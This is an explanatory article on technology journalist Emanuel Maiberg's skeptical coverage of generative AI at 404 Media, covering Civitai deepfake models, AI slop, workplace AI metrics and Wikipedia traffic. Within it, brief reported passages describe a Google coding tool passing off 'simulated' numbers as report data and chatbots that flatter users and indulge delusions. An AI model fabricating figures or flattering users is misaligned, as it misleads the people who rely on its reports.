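# Emanuel Maiberg's skepticism about the AI industry

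## Who is Emanuel Maiberg, and how does he say AI should be covered?

Emanuel Maiberg is a technology journalist and one of the four founders of 404 Media, a news site owned by its reporters. Much of his work there covers generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, rather than older machine learning such as face recognition or the algorithms that rank social media feeds. He is an AI skeptic, a term used loosely for anyone who doubts the industry's claims about what AI can do, what it is worth or where it is heading. Maiberg mostly doubts its worth. He thinks the industry depends on hype, meaning claims that go beyond the evidence and are made by people who benefit when others believe them, and that much of what people do with the products is bad.

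Emanuel Maiberg joined Motherboard, the technology section of Vice, as a weekend editor in May 2016, according to Ahmed (2023), in *Motherboard exec editor Maiberg to depart*. He later served as news editor and managing editor, and he was executive editor when he left in August 2023, after Vice's bankruptcy and sale. Jason Koebler, Samantha Cole and Joseph Cox also left Motherboard, and that month the four launched 404 Media, which TheWrap described as a journalist-owned company. At the site's second anniversary party, which 404 Media (2025) recorded and released as a podcast, Cole said that each of them had put in $1,000, and Koebler said that the whole business plan was to do good journalism and hope that people subscribed. The site also runs advertising and takes sponsors, but it depends on its subscribers.

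Maiberg did not choose AI as his beat. His 404 Media author page, *Emanuel Maiberg*, lists his interests as "little known communities and processes that shape technology, troublemakers, and petty beefs", and his 2026 stories include ones about a Wikipedia cofounder's ban from the site and a software update that switched off the air conditioning in Amazon delivery vans. He has said that the team at Motherboard moved on whenever a technology faded. With generative AI, 404 Media's founders realized only later that they were writing about almost nothing else.

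### Reporting what people do

Maiberg set out his approach most fully in 404 Media's year-in-review podcast, which the founders recorded on December 16, 2024. The technology columnist Casey Newton had just published an attack on AI skepticism, and other writers were answering it at length. Maiberg found the exchange useful but thought his own work was separate from it. "Is AI gonna destroy the world or not? I don't know," he said. He did know that AI was damaging Google's search results and Google Books, and that people were using it to make sexual images of real people without their consent. He said the site's job was to focus on "what people are actually doing".

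Koebler described the same practice, saying the site had little interest in covering each new OpenAI model but a lot in how the models "filter down into the real world" and where their training data came from. Cox preferred the word "realistically" to "skeptically" to describe this coverage.

Maiberg has a decent argument for starting with how AI is used, which he borrowed from Edward Ongweso Jr., a former Motherboard colleague. Software can work badly and still do damage once someone installs it, though much of the public debate treats AI as either fake or dangerous. Maiberg's example was a faulty program that filters job applications. Applicants lose out even though it works poorly, and the employer can blame the program for discrimination that used to be the fault of the personnel department or the chief executive. A reporter who looks at who is using the program, and on whom, is more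 likely to find this story than one who asks only how capable it is.

Maiberg gave two reasons, without separating them, why the approach turns up so much bad news. When you look at what the technology does, "you see a lot of bad examples", and the site wants to expose those examples because it wants to do some good. In January 2024, when AI-made sexual images of Taylor Swift were spreading across social media, he had explained in 404 Media's staff column how exposure does good. He wrote that abuse would continue until the makers of AI tools took safeguards more seriously or someone forced them to. He added that, whatever libertarian ideas venture capitalists proclaim, the people who run the AI companies "buckle" when the public scrutinizes the results.

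At the anniversary party, Cole read out a list of changes that followed the site's reporting. A library ebook service promised to remove low-quality AI-generated books after Maiberg found them flooding libraries. Coca-Cola pulled an AI-powered advertisement that contained made-up quotations from authors, and Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models, banned the models that made nonconsensual sexual content. The site compiled the list itself, and companies change policy for several reasons at once, but the pattern fits what Maiberg said would happen.

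Maiberg tells readers who accuse the site of hating technology that the founders don't hate it, they just "focus on what it actually does". He said that some of the technology was cool and had potential, that he wanted people to use it for good, and that he would be delighted with a robot that did his chores. It bothered him that nobody he respected was making this optimistic case. The loudest optimist was Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist who wrote *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Maiberg thought that Andreessen's side, the accelerationists who want AI built fast and with few restraints, had already beaten the people who urged caution. He heard none of the industry's critics ask what a technology that was good for people would look like, which he called "just kind of a bummer".

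Cox asked him whether nobody took the position because AI had no good uses or because nobody had anything to gain by taking it. Maiberg said it was a bit of both. Andreessen had taken the pro-AI side, so his opponents naturally took the other, and there also weren't "a ton of good examples". Maiberg did not consider that his own site could look for some. Reporting on what people do with AI can include a radiologist or a blind person who finds an AI tool useful.

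He is less hostile in conversation than this may suggest. On an episode for subscribers, 404 Media's founders discussed Glorb, a musician who writes and composes SpongeBob-themed rap and uses AI only for the characters' voices. Maiberg said he liked the songs and expected some trained musicians to adopt such tools much as they had adopted others. At the anniversary party, a reader asked who was to blame for delusions that seem to grow out of conversations with chatbots. Maiberg blamed the companies for building chatbots that flatter users and indulge every idea, but added that they "did not invent" mental health problems and that no software update would solve them.

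### The complaints about SpongeBob and 4chan

The founders had already defended their approach once before that podcast, in the autumn of 2023, when the site was about two months old. Two stories had drawn what 404 Media's *Why We Cover AI the Way We Do* called "a lot of, let's say, feedback".

In the first story, Cole reported that people were using Microsoft's Bing Image Creator to make pictures of SpongeBob and other cartoon characters flying planes at the twin towers. The second, 404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images*, came a day later and reported that users of the anonymous forum had organized a campaign to make racist pictures with the same tool. Their thread linked to a visual guide that showed newcomers how to generate an image, caption it to look like a political advertisement, and post it to Telegram, Twitter and Instagram. The first image in the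 guide seemed to use the trick Cole had described, with an Orthodox Jew in place of the cartoon character.

Tim Sweeney, the founder and chief executive of the games company Epic Games, sent the site questions about how it covered AI. The site's founders answered his and other readers' questions in a bonus episode for paying subscribers, which they advertised with a warning that it contained "a lot of shouting". They made the episode free in December 2024.

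Some criticism from outside the site accused the reporters of manufacturing the scandal. Solana, in *Realignment?*, a column for the tech newsletter Pirate Wires, called the founders the industry's new "hall monitors" and their work "hysterical safetyism", in which journalists get a machine to produce something offensive and then write about how offensive it is. The complaint would be serious if the reporters' own prompts were the only evidence, since they are a poor guide to what people are doing with a tool. Cole did make some of the pictures herself. But 404 Media's *SpongeBob, AI, and a Crisis Among Ticket Resellers* explained that a number of people had found the trick, and the 4chan campaign needed no help from a journalist.

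Solana also misjudged the founders' mood when he wrote that they saw the images as an existential crisis. In 404 Media's *Behind the Blog* that week, Cole said she had no problem with anyone making such memes, and that her desktop background was now a picture of the Nintendo character Kirby in a cockpit with skyscrapers ahead. To her, the story was that Microsoft's tool would draw pictures that the company's policies should have made impossible.

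Another objection was that none of this was new. Werdmuller (2023), in *Bing Is Generating Images of SpongeBob Doing 9/11*, noted on the day of Cole's story that anyone could draw the same scene in Photoshop, though he suspected that a few brands would mind Microsoft hosting the tool. A month later, Garbage Day's *Everyone stop being ridiculous for like five minutes* made the same argument much more forcefully, without naming 404 Media. It said that reporters could have written every one of these stories about Photoshop fifteen years earlier, and that they had. It also argued that generative AI had not introduced "a single new problem", and that breathless articles about forbidden images gave politicians and platforms an excuse to keep putting off older problems.

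The objection works well against the SpongeBob story but less well against the 4chan story. The racist content was old, but the site stressed that the tool was free, very fast and required no skill. Photoshop takes time to learn, so a forum that wants recruits to make propaganda for an afternoon does better with a tool that only needs a text prompt. The guide and the thread don't show whether the campaign put more racist images online than 4chan would have without Bing. *Garbage Day* was also critical of the industry. It concluded that governments should regulate AI companies along with everyone else, which is close to Maiberg's conclusion in his column on the Taylor Swift images.

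Looking back in December 2024, Maiberg said the founders had responded to all this by focusing on what people are doing, the same words he used for the rule. That covers the two stories well enough, and it also shows that the rule is wider than a rule about harm. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, keeps a public log of AI failures. In its entry on the SpongeBob affair, *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters* (2023), it classified the affair as a "hazard" and not an "incident" because nobody had reported direct harm. If present harms are strictly damage that has already happened to identifiable people or institutions, they include the fake images of Taylor Swift but not obviously those of Kirby.

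### What the stories cannot count

Stories chosen this way show that a harm exists, how it works and who suffers from it, but not how common it is relative to the benefits. Suppose people make a million images a day with some tool, and one in ten thousand is a sexual image of a real person who never agreed to it. That is a hundred such images a day, far more than four reporters could write up. If the share were one in ten, the reporters would publish about the same number of stories, so readers could not tell from the stories which share was correct.

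All news has this problem. Newspapers report plane crashes and not safe landings, but readers don't conclude that most flights crash, because they have flown or know people who have. In 2023, readers had far less firsthand experience with image generators to compare with the stories about them. The business model probably adds to the slant. Koebler says a small site survives on scoops that readers can't find elsewhere, so it has little reason to report that a chatbot saved an accountant an hour.

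Maiberg says openly that the site picks out bad examples, and he explains why. He does not say that this selection limits what he can conclude, and in the same conversation he made claims about quantity without offering figures. He said that slop, the low-quality AI material that people publish in bulk, was "the majority of the output" and that the technology's result had "overwhelmingly" been slop. When he judged what people do with image generators, he insisted that he was not being negative: "I've looked at the evidence. It's not good." But much of that evidence was what a reporter looking for abuse would find.

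He may have been right about the public internet, where anyone who scrolled through Facebook in 2024 could see AI spam, but private use is harder to see. In the subscriber episode, Koebler admitted to laughing at songs his friends had made about each other with the music generator Suno, and Maiberg agreed that memes for the group chat were a proven use of generative AI, "one of the few". Such jokes stay in the group chat, while spammers try to show their pictures to as many strangers as possible. So even an honest observer who counts what turns up in public will overestimate how much of AI's use is spam.

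The founders' own working habits also support this. Koebler said in the year-end podcast that automatic transcription saved him "hours and hours", and that machine translation had changed how he reports. Cole wondered whether transcription counted as generative AI, since it creates nothing new, and Koebler thought reasonable people could disagree about the definition. If the useful tools count as older machine learning and the spam counts as generative AI, generative AI will look worse than it would under a broader definition. Like Maiberg, Koebler made a sweeping comparison without numbers to support it, saying that "far more people" were using AI to spam than to make anything good.

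None of this applies to stories that don't depend on how often something happens. A fake nude harms the woman whose classmates pass it around, even if millions of other people used the same software to write cover letters. And if a company says its safeguards block a certain kind of image, one such image is enough to disprove the claim.

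## How does he test what AI companies say?

A company's claim that a certain kind of image is rare is harder to disprove than a claim that its safeguards block it, because somebody has to count the images. For a year and a half, Maiberg had no such count for Civitai, a model-sharing site whose users also post the pictures they make. Civitai allowed both pornography and models that reproduce real people's faces, but it banned posts that combined the two. Maiberg reported that users combined them anyway, at first on the site and later mostly elsewhere.

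### Civitai's 20%

In December 2023, Maiberg published an investigation of OctoML, the cloud company that generated images for Civitai's users. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* described leaked internal messages in which OctoML staff worried that some pictures "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML had checked 50,000 images and judged 60% of them explicit.

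Civitai's founder and chief executive, Justin Maier, gave his side to Sharon Goldman, then a writer at VentureBeat. In *I interviewed the founder of Civitai, an AI platform accused of deepfakes*, Maier called the accusations misleading. He said OctoML's figure dated from June 2023, when Civitai was still testing its image generator internally. The company now said that "less than 20% of the posted content" was PG-13 or above. Maier blamed a small number of bad actors for "making us an easy target".

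Both percentages could have been true, because OctoML counted pictures that people generated, while Maier was talking about pictures that people posted. Civitai told Goldman that its users were generating 3 million images a day. According to later data, they publicly posted about 21,000 a day that month, roughly one for every 140 generated. If users kept the pornography to themselves, the posted share could have been far lower than OctoML's 60%.

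In 404 Media's podcast episode *The AI Exodus Begins* (2025), Maiberg recalled that Civitai's representatives had called his reporting unfair because adult content was a minority of what was on the site. He could not settle the question at the time and could only answer that the main page showed "a never ending stream of adult content". Civitai had a point, since explicit images on the site attract more engagement than clean ones, so a page of top images will exaggerate their share.

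Two researchers at the University of Zurich made the count, and one of them contacted Maiberg after reading a later story. For *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, Wagner and Cetinic (2025) collected the records of 40.6 million images that users had posted publicly between November 2022 and December 2024. They used Civitai's own ratings, which follow the American film system, and counted everything above PG as "not safe for work". Maier had used the same cutoff, so their figures are a direct test of his claim.

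| Share | What it counts | When |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Explicit images in OctoML's sample of generated images | June 2023, according to Civitai |
| Under 20% | Posted content rated PG-13 or above, according to Civitai | December 2023 |
| 55% | Posted images rated above PG, in Wagner and Cetinic | October 2023 |
| 56% | The same | December 2023 |
| 80% | The same | December 2024 |

Maier was wrong by a wide margin. In the data, the share was below 20% only in November 2022, when users posted 3,451 images. For his figure to be right for December 2023, the researchers would have had to miss about 1.2 million clean images posted that month, and they found fewer than 300,000.

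Maiberg erred in the other direction. Reading from a graph on the podcast, he said "it looks like 90%" of the site was now adult content, but the monthly share never went above 81%. He also called Civitai "just a porn site", which the totals don't establish because they include PG-13 pictures that few people would call pornography. He argued that the real share was higher than the ratings suggested, since some users mislabel their uploads to avoid moderators. But Wagner and Cetinic warn of an error that could inflate the share. Automatic filters wrongly flag images of women as explicit more often than images of men, and women outnumbered men six to one in their sample.

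When Maiberg went back to Maier in 2025, Maier stood by what he had told VentureBeat but, by Maiberg's account, conceded that people's reasons for using the site had changed around the beginning of 2024. The explicit share rose steeply then, from 59% in January to 73% in April. But it had been at or near half since February 2023, so the change in 2024 doesn't justify his original claim.

### The ban on models of real people

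OctoML stopped working with Civitai within days of Maiberg's 2023 story. Civitai added a filter that blocked requests for nude pictures of certain celebrities, but when 404 Media tested it, the generator still produced sexual images of others. The models of real people stayed on the site for another year and a half.

Civitai then lost its ability to take card payments, effective May 23, 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month it also banned every model designed to reproduce a real person. Civitai attributed the ban partly to new laws in the United States and Europe, while 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* also credited pressure from payment processors and 404 Media's own reporting. Maiberg thinks AI companies give in to public scrutiny. In this case, scrutiny led Civitai to add filters fairly quickly, but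 itban­ned the models only when its income was at risk. His stories may have influenced the payment companies, though nothing those companies have said publicly shows it.

Relying on payment companies is also a crude way to enforce consent. Samantha Cole pointed out on the podcast that they class all sexual content as high risk and often drop adults who make legal, consensual material along with the abusers.

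After the ban, the researchers told Maiberg that Civitai had removed more than 50,000 models of real people. Their published paper gives a lower number, 33,804, because its data ends in January 2025. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025), a separate study, counted more than 34,000 such models, the great majority of them on Civitai.

Maiberg concluded from the 50,000 figure that "tens of thousands of people" had models made of them. That confuses the number of models with the number of people, since a popular actress may have a dozen models. Wagner and Cetinic identified 8,243 individuals. The true number is higher, because they could identify only people with some public record and discarded doubtful cases, but nobody has shown that it reaches tens of thousands.

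Actors were the most common targets, and adult performers were the second most common among women. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* also found at least one user offering a reward for a model of a private person with no significant presence online. A model of someone's face is not itself a sexual image, and the counts don't show what users did with each model. But Maiberg saw the requests that Civitai users typed, and some were for sexual images of real people. The harm to those people is well documented, though not its total extent.

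Users had begun saving the models before Civitai deleted them. In 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, Maiberg compared the researchers' list of deleted models with an archive the users had built. He found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, a multibillion-dollar platform for sharing AI models, which advertises its ethics. The uploaders had given them bland names such as "Test model".

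In one of his more careful stories, Maiberg noted that Hugging Face had no explicit rule against models of real people, and that a model produces sexual images only if somebody asks for them. Two of the models depicted Vladimir Putin, whom people might reasonably want to mock, but the vast majority depicted female celebrities. Hugging Face did not answer his questions.

More than a week later, the AI newsletter Transformer confirmed the main finding. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that the models were still up, including one for making sexual content with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. Transformer went further than Maiberg and said the material it found broke Hugging Face's existing policy. The company replied that its team was always working to identify such content, and removed some of the models after Transformer sent it the links. A later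 follow-up, *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, reported that most of the uploaders still had accounts, though some or all of their content was gone.

### Going to the employees

Outsiders could check Civitai's figure because the images were public, but they can't check a company's claims about how much of its code AI writes or how eagerly its staff have adopted the tools. In the spring of 2026, Maiberg investigated several such claims using employees' accounts and internal documents. The resulting 404 Media stories carry his byline, which he shares with Jason Koebler on the one about Microsoft.

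The Amazon story has the best support. Amazon had ranked employees by how much they used AI tools, then closed the ranking and said it had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use. In 404 Media's *Amazon Shuts Down Internal AI Leaderboard After Employees Cheated*, several employees told Maiberg they suspected the real reasons were cheating and cost, and some admitted to cheating. The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*, relaying Financial Times reporting, quoted a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, telling staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." Treadwell also acknowledged the extra costs.

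One of Maiberg's sources at Amazon started cheating after hearing in a performance review that they weren't using AI enough, according to Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating*. This is one person's account, and it conflicts with Amazon's statement to employees that their usage would not count in reviews, which Fortune (2026) reported. The broader problem doesn't depend on that account, because Fortune found a similar ranking at Meta, where an employee had built a dashboard that ranked colleagues by tokens, the small units of text in which AI companies measure use. If workers run pointless tasks to climb a ranking, high usage is weak evidence for investors that the tools help, though it doesn't show that they are useless. Amazon now tracks how much useful AI-generated code its developers put into service, which suggests that some of the code is useful.

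*Microsoft Wants to 'Make People Addicted' to its New AI Assistant* (Koebler and Maiberg, 2026) quoted a planning document for Scout, an assistant that manages calendars, email and expenses. The plan's first phase was "Make people addicted." The document listed two executives as its authors, including Omar Shahine, who leads the project. It also said that they had written it with AI and that a human had verified every sentence.

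Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff that addiction was "absolutely a non goal" and that he was not sure what the document was. 404 Media's *Satya Nadella ‘Not Sure’ Who Said Microsoft Wanted to Make Addictive AI* replied that the original article had named the people who wrote the document, and that Microsoft had ignored questions about the word "addicted" before publication and then complained to another outlet. Nadella may well oppose addictive products, but the project's head had put his name on a plan for one.

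It is less certain what Shahine meant by the word. The text under the heading describes features that make people "depend on it daily", which is how many software companies describe a successful product. The document is evidence of intention, but it offers little evidence about whether Scout harms anyone. It also fits badly with the idea that AI products are useless, since it describes more than 1,000 Microsoft employees using the tool and many others requesting it.

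Maiberg's evidence is weaker for claims about how good the technology is. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had said that AI generates 75% of the company's new code. 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks* (2026) described dozens of jokes from an internal message board. In one popular post, an employee asked Google's coding tool where it got the numbers in a report, and it replied that another AI agent had "simulated" them. The post had more than 400 upvotes, so the frustration is real, but people rarely make memes about software that works, and Google has well over 100,000 employees.

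None of this contradicts Google's 75% figure. One joke, about reviewers facing enormous changes that a colleague produced with AI, makes sense only if AI is writing a lot of code. Two employees gave Maiberg more useful evidence. One said that testing and human review had replaced code generation as the bottleneck, and described pressure to exaggerate how long projects would have taken without AI. If such pressure is common, Google's claims about time saved deserve more suspicion than its claim about the share of code.

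Google's spokesperson told Maiberg that it was "critical that we maintain humans in the loop". After the story came out, the company asked him to run a new version of the statement without that line, according to a note by Maiberg that Willison (2026) quoted. Decrypt (2026), in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, reported that AI wrote most of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, a figure the laboratory gave in October. A company can therefore truthfully say that AI writes most of its code while engineers are still involved in most changes.

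Maiberg made a much larger claim in 404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains*. He wrote that the productivity gains the companies boast about had not led to "more or better products, shorter work weeks, or better consumer experiences". His evidence was interviews with anonymous developers and posts from programming forums. One specific account, which Slashdot reproduced under the same headline, came from an engineer at a large technology company who had trouble keeping a mental picture of code that AI had written, and who thought the push to use AI had made it harder to learn the company's systems as a new hire. But a developer's feeling of losing a skill is weaker evidence than a test of that skill, and developers who are happy with the tools have less reason to contact a reporter.

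Newport, a writer on technology and work, gives a more mixed picture from a broader sample in *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*. Most of the more than 300 developers Newport surveyed had moved from writing code to directing AI agents. One senior engineer first reported that a week's task now took two days. Months later, the engineer wrote again to say that AI-written features had twice crashed the company's product and that he had gone back to writing most of his code by hand. His experience supports what Maiberg's sources say about the risks of handing too much work to AI, but he still found it useful for tests and throwaway scripts.

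The education story concerns a scientific claim, not a company's. Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan of Hangzhou Normal University combined 51 studies and concluded that ChatGPT improved students' learning. Their paper drew nearly half a million readers and more than 500 citations, according to Computing's *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*. In 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education* (2026), Maiberg reported that the journal had withdrawn the paper over discrepancies in the analysis. He quoted two researchers who said the paper had pooled poor studies, some from disreputable journals.

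The first version of his own story made the retraction sound bigger by mistakenly attributing it to Nature, one of the most prestigious journals in science. He corrected the story to say that it came from *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, which has the same publisher. The retraction removes a popular piece of evidence that ChatGPT helps students, but it leaves open whether ChatGPT does help them.

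### Evidence that AI is getting better

Skepticism about a company's statements doesn't help much when anyone can check the result. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A computer has checked the proof. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, also reported a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, and OpenAI denies having seen it. A reporter with Maiberg's instincts would be right to investigate who had the idea first, though the answer wouldn't affect whether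 the proof is correct.

Proofs are a favorable case for AI because a computer can check whether they are right, which it can't do for most office work. Newport similarly says that nearly all the recent breakthroughs have come in mathematics and computer code. But Maiberg's sources at Google and elsewhere were complaining about how the tools of spring 2026 handled code.

The best evidence on how fast those tools are improving comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. METR saw internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative,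 so readers have to rely on METR's judgment. Google DeepMind, by contrast, told Decrypt's readers in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress.

The two laboratories' results may differ because their tools or their measurements do. Either way, METR's estimate is hard to reconcile with the view that the coding tools are mostly hype, and anonymous complaints from the previous spring can't outweigh it. Maiberg could still be right that none of this has given customers better products, since faster research in a laboratory doesn't by itself produce a better phone or a shorter work week. To show that he is right, he would need a count, similar to the Zurich data, of what software companies shipped before and after they adopted AI, and a measure of how well those products worked.

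## What does he mean by "AI slop", and what does he think it costs?

On 404 Media's year-end podcast in December 2024, Maiberg wondered whether the word of the year was "Shrimp Jesus", a name for AI pictures that merged Christ with shrimp. Koebler told him it was "slop". Maiberg thought that word described generative AI better than any forecast of utopia or ruin, because most of what the technology produced was slop. He said that what was actually happening was "ugly images on Facebook". He admitted that people were already overusing the word.

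Maiberg didn't define "slop". That May, Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, had called it "the new name for unwanted AI-generated content". Maiberg usually uses the word more narrowly, for poor material that people publish in bulk to make money from attention. He has also reported on damage that generative AI does without producing slop, and it's easy to confuse the two.

### How slop pays

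Koebler did most of the early reporting on the business, including the Shrimp Jesus stories. AI pictures cost almost nothing to make, so a spammer can profit even if nearly all of them fail. Suppose a picture costs a tenth of a cent to make, and one in a thousand catches on and earns five dollars from a platform that pays for popular posts. The spammer spends a dollar to earn five, and does best by posting as many pictures as possible. Hiring an illustrator at $50 a picture would cost $50,000 to earn the same five dollars.

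Koebler calls this a brute-force attack in his 404 Media essay *AI Slop Is a Brute Force Attack on the Algorithms That Control Reality*. In computer security, the term means trying every possible password until one works. Spammers try every kind of picture until a platform's algorithm promotes one, then make more like it, so the subjects keep changing. In a passage that appears in Pixel Envy's *Elon Musk-Themed A.I. Slop*, Koebler recalled that strange Jesus pictures, dream homes and birthday posts were doing well on Facebook one August. Some months later, the spammers had moved on to inspirational stories about Elon Musk, aimed at Americans.

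Many of the people doing this probably earn very little. The journalist Constance Grady, whom Willison quoted in 2024, wrote that people could lose money on a junk e-book priced at 99 cents, and that the real money came from teaching others to make them. Koebler found the same trade in India, where an influencer's YouTube page was full of lessons on running "USA CHANNELS". Judging by the amount of slop, plenty of people think it pays, and that belief is enough to keep them making it.

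Everyone else has to sort through the slop. Koebler said on the podcast that human work had become "a lot harder to find" and that slop had devalued it. In a 2026 essay, he described a "Zombie Internet" in which people talk to bots, to other people and to people who have set bots to work. He wrote that filtering out the AI writing was exhausting.

Maiberg's own contribution was to follow AI material from the Facebook feed to the places where people look things up or settle disputes.

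### Books

In 2024, Maiberg searched Google Books for "As of my last knowledge update", a phrase that ChatGPT often produced. He reported in 404 Media that most of the books in the first eight pages of results seemed to be AI-generated and were not about AI. One, a guide to Twitter from March 2024, explained how to become verified under the rules of September 2021, before Musk bought the company and began selling verification to anyone.

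Google replied, correctly, that the books had appeared for "an uncommon, specific search query". Of the AI-generated books on Google Books, Maiberg's search could find only those whose publishers had carelessly left the phrase in, so it proves that such books are there but not how many. He was also worried about Google's Ngram viewer, which researchers use to chart how often words appear in books from 1500 to 2019. Google said that none of the books he had flagged had entered the tool's data, but it didn't promise to keep such books out in future, and it removed none of them from Google Books. When Maiberg said that December that AI was damaging Google Books, he had evidence of junk in the search results but was still only predicting damage to research.

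Friends of the writer and photographer Kaleb Horton published obituaries of him on September 27, 2025. Maiberg reported in 404 Media's *AI-Generated Biography on Amazon Tries to Capitalize on the Death* that some of them then found a "biography" of Horton for sale. The book was 74 pages long and had the same date as the obituaries, according to Government Technology's *How long did it take for an AI-generated biography to appear*. That article cited the speed of publication, and a cover portrait that looked nothing like Horton, as signs of AI. Matt Pearce, a journalist who knew Horton, said that slop like this was "insulting the legacies of the dead".

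Amazon allows AI-generated books and removes some of the worst. Pixel Envy's *Amazon Will Print Book-Length A.I. Gibberish on Demand* described one about the activist Charlie Kirk that became a best seller after his killing in September 2025. Amazon took it down after dozens of scathing reviews. Indicator's *Amazon is selling hundreds of seemingly AI-generated biographies for children* says that a reporter sent Amazon a list of suspected AI-generated biographies, and the company removed 198 of them before the article was published. Amazon earns money from sales of these books and from the ads their publishers buy, so it has some reason to be slow to remove them.

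Librarians told 404 Media that public libraries were already spending taxpayers' money on low-quality AI-generated books, too. Literary Hub's *Libraries are already contending with crappy, AI-generated books*, which praised Maiberg's reporting, explained that libraries get most of their e-books through two services, OverDrive and Hoopla.

Books also provide the best available test of Maiberg's claim that slop is most of the output. Two business school professors collected data on 10 million books published on Amazon over five years. They found that new e-books rose from around 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 at the end of 2025, according to FlowingData's *Generated book slop* (2026), which cites a New York Times article. If human authors kept publishing at the 2022 rate, about two in three new e-books exist because of AI. Maiberg's phrase "the majority" would then be correct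 for Amazon's new e-books, a year after he said it, if most of the extra books are bad. Amazon says its own figures don't show that much growth, but it won't release them.

Nonfiction attracted the most AI writing, and readers are more likely to rely on what a nonfiction book says. The professors had expected romance to attract the most, because romance sells.

### TikTok and the phone farm

View counts give some indication of a video's audience, which a count of titles doesn't give for books. In February 2025, Maiberg reported in 404 Media's *AI Slop of Musk and Trump on TikTok* that 400 videos with AI-generated voices of Musk and Trump making vaguely motivational remarks had more than 700 million views, an average of about 1.75 million each. He credited the count to Mantzarlis (2025), who published it in *Musk & Trump AI motivational slopaganda got 700 million TikTok views*.

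Others have since found similar audiences. Indicator's *Fake verdicts, fake lawyers* identified 24 YouTube channels of mostly or entirely AI-generated courtroom and police content, with more than 1.7 billion views. NewsGuard (2025) found 73 TikTok accounts posting thousands of fake videos of the British prime minister, apparently for money. These numbers are hard to reconcile with the definition of slop as unwanted content. Some viewers must have believed the voices were real, and others may have just liked the videos, but view counts don't distinguish between them.

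Maiberg did more of his own reporting on Doublespeed, a startup that sells AI-generated influencers to advertisers. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm Marc Andreessen cofounded, had invested $1 million in it. 404 Media's *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* reported that the service clearly broke every major platform's rules against inauthentic behavior. Clients paid between $1,500 and $7,500 a month, according to Futurism. Doublespeed's cofounder Zuhair Lakhani confirmed on X that the company had built a phone farm, called it "pretty sick", and wrote that its first purpose had been "replacing human creators with ai".

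A phone farm runs fake accounts on a rack of real smartphones, so they look like ordinary users to a platform. A hacker broke into Doublespeed's phone farm and told Maiberg. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers* reported that the hacker could control more than 1,000 phones and had warned the company on October 31, but still had access when Maiberg published. Doublespeed didn't answer Maiberg's questions. The hacker also supplied a list of more than 400 TikTok accounts, and 404 Media found about 200 of them promoting products, mostly without disclosing that the posts were ads, according to IBTimes UK's *1,100 Phones, Zero Humans*. That is fewer than the "thousands" in the first headline, which referred to what the startup was offering. A hacker later broke in again and tried to make the accounts post memes calling a16z the "antichrist", 404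 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm* reported.

### Wikipedia, Reddit and the courts

Wikipedia is losing readers for almost the opposite reason. AI answers, often drawn from its articles, are good enough, or at least convenient enough, that people don't click through to the site.

In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, said that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% compared with the same months of 2024. Maiberg reported the drop in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, along with a weakness in the count. That May, the foundation had noticed a surge of apparently human visitors, mostly from Brazil, who turned out to be bots. It improved its filter and applied it to the previous several months. Marshall Miller, a senior director at the foundation, told Maiberg that because the detection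 methods had changed, "we can't make exact comparisons". Some of the 8% drop may come from bots that the old filter missed in 2024. Miller also blamed social media, especially video, for drawing younger people away, though the headline mentions only AI.

Google disputes outside reports of dramatic declines in clicks to websites. Reid, who runs Google Search, wrote in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) that the total number of clicks from Google's search results to websites was "relatively stable", with some sites losing traffic and others gaining it. Reid said the outside reports were often flawed but published no figures.

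The best evidence on Wikipedia comes from *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026). Google launched AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, for all American users in May 2024, but not in Germany or France until 2025. The researchers matched about half a million English articles to their German versions and compared visits from search engines before and after the change, then did the same with French. English traffic fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the loss among people who saw the AI answers was probably larger.

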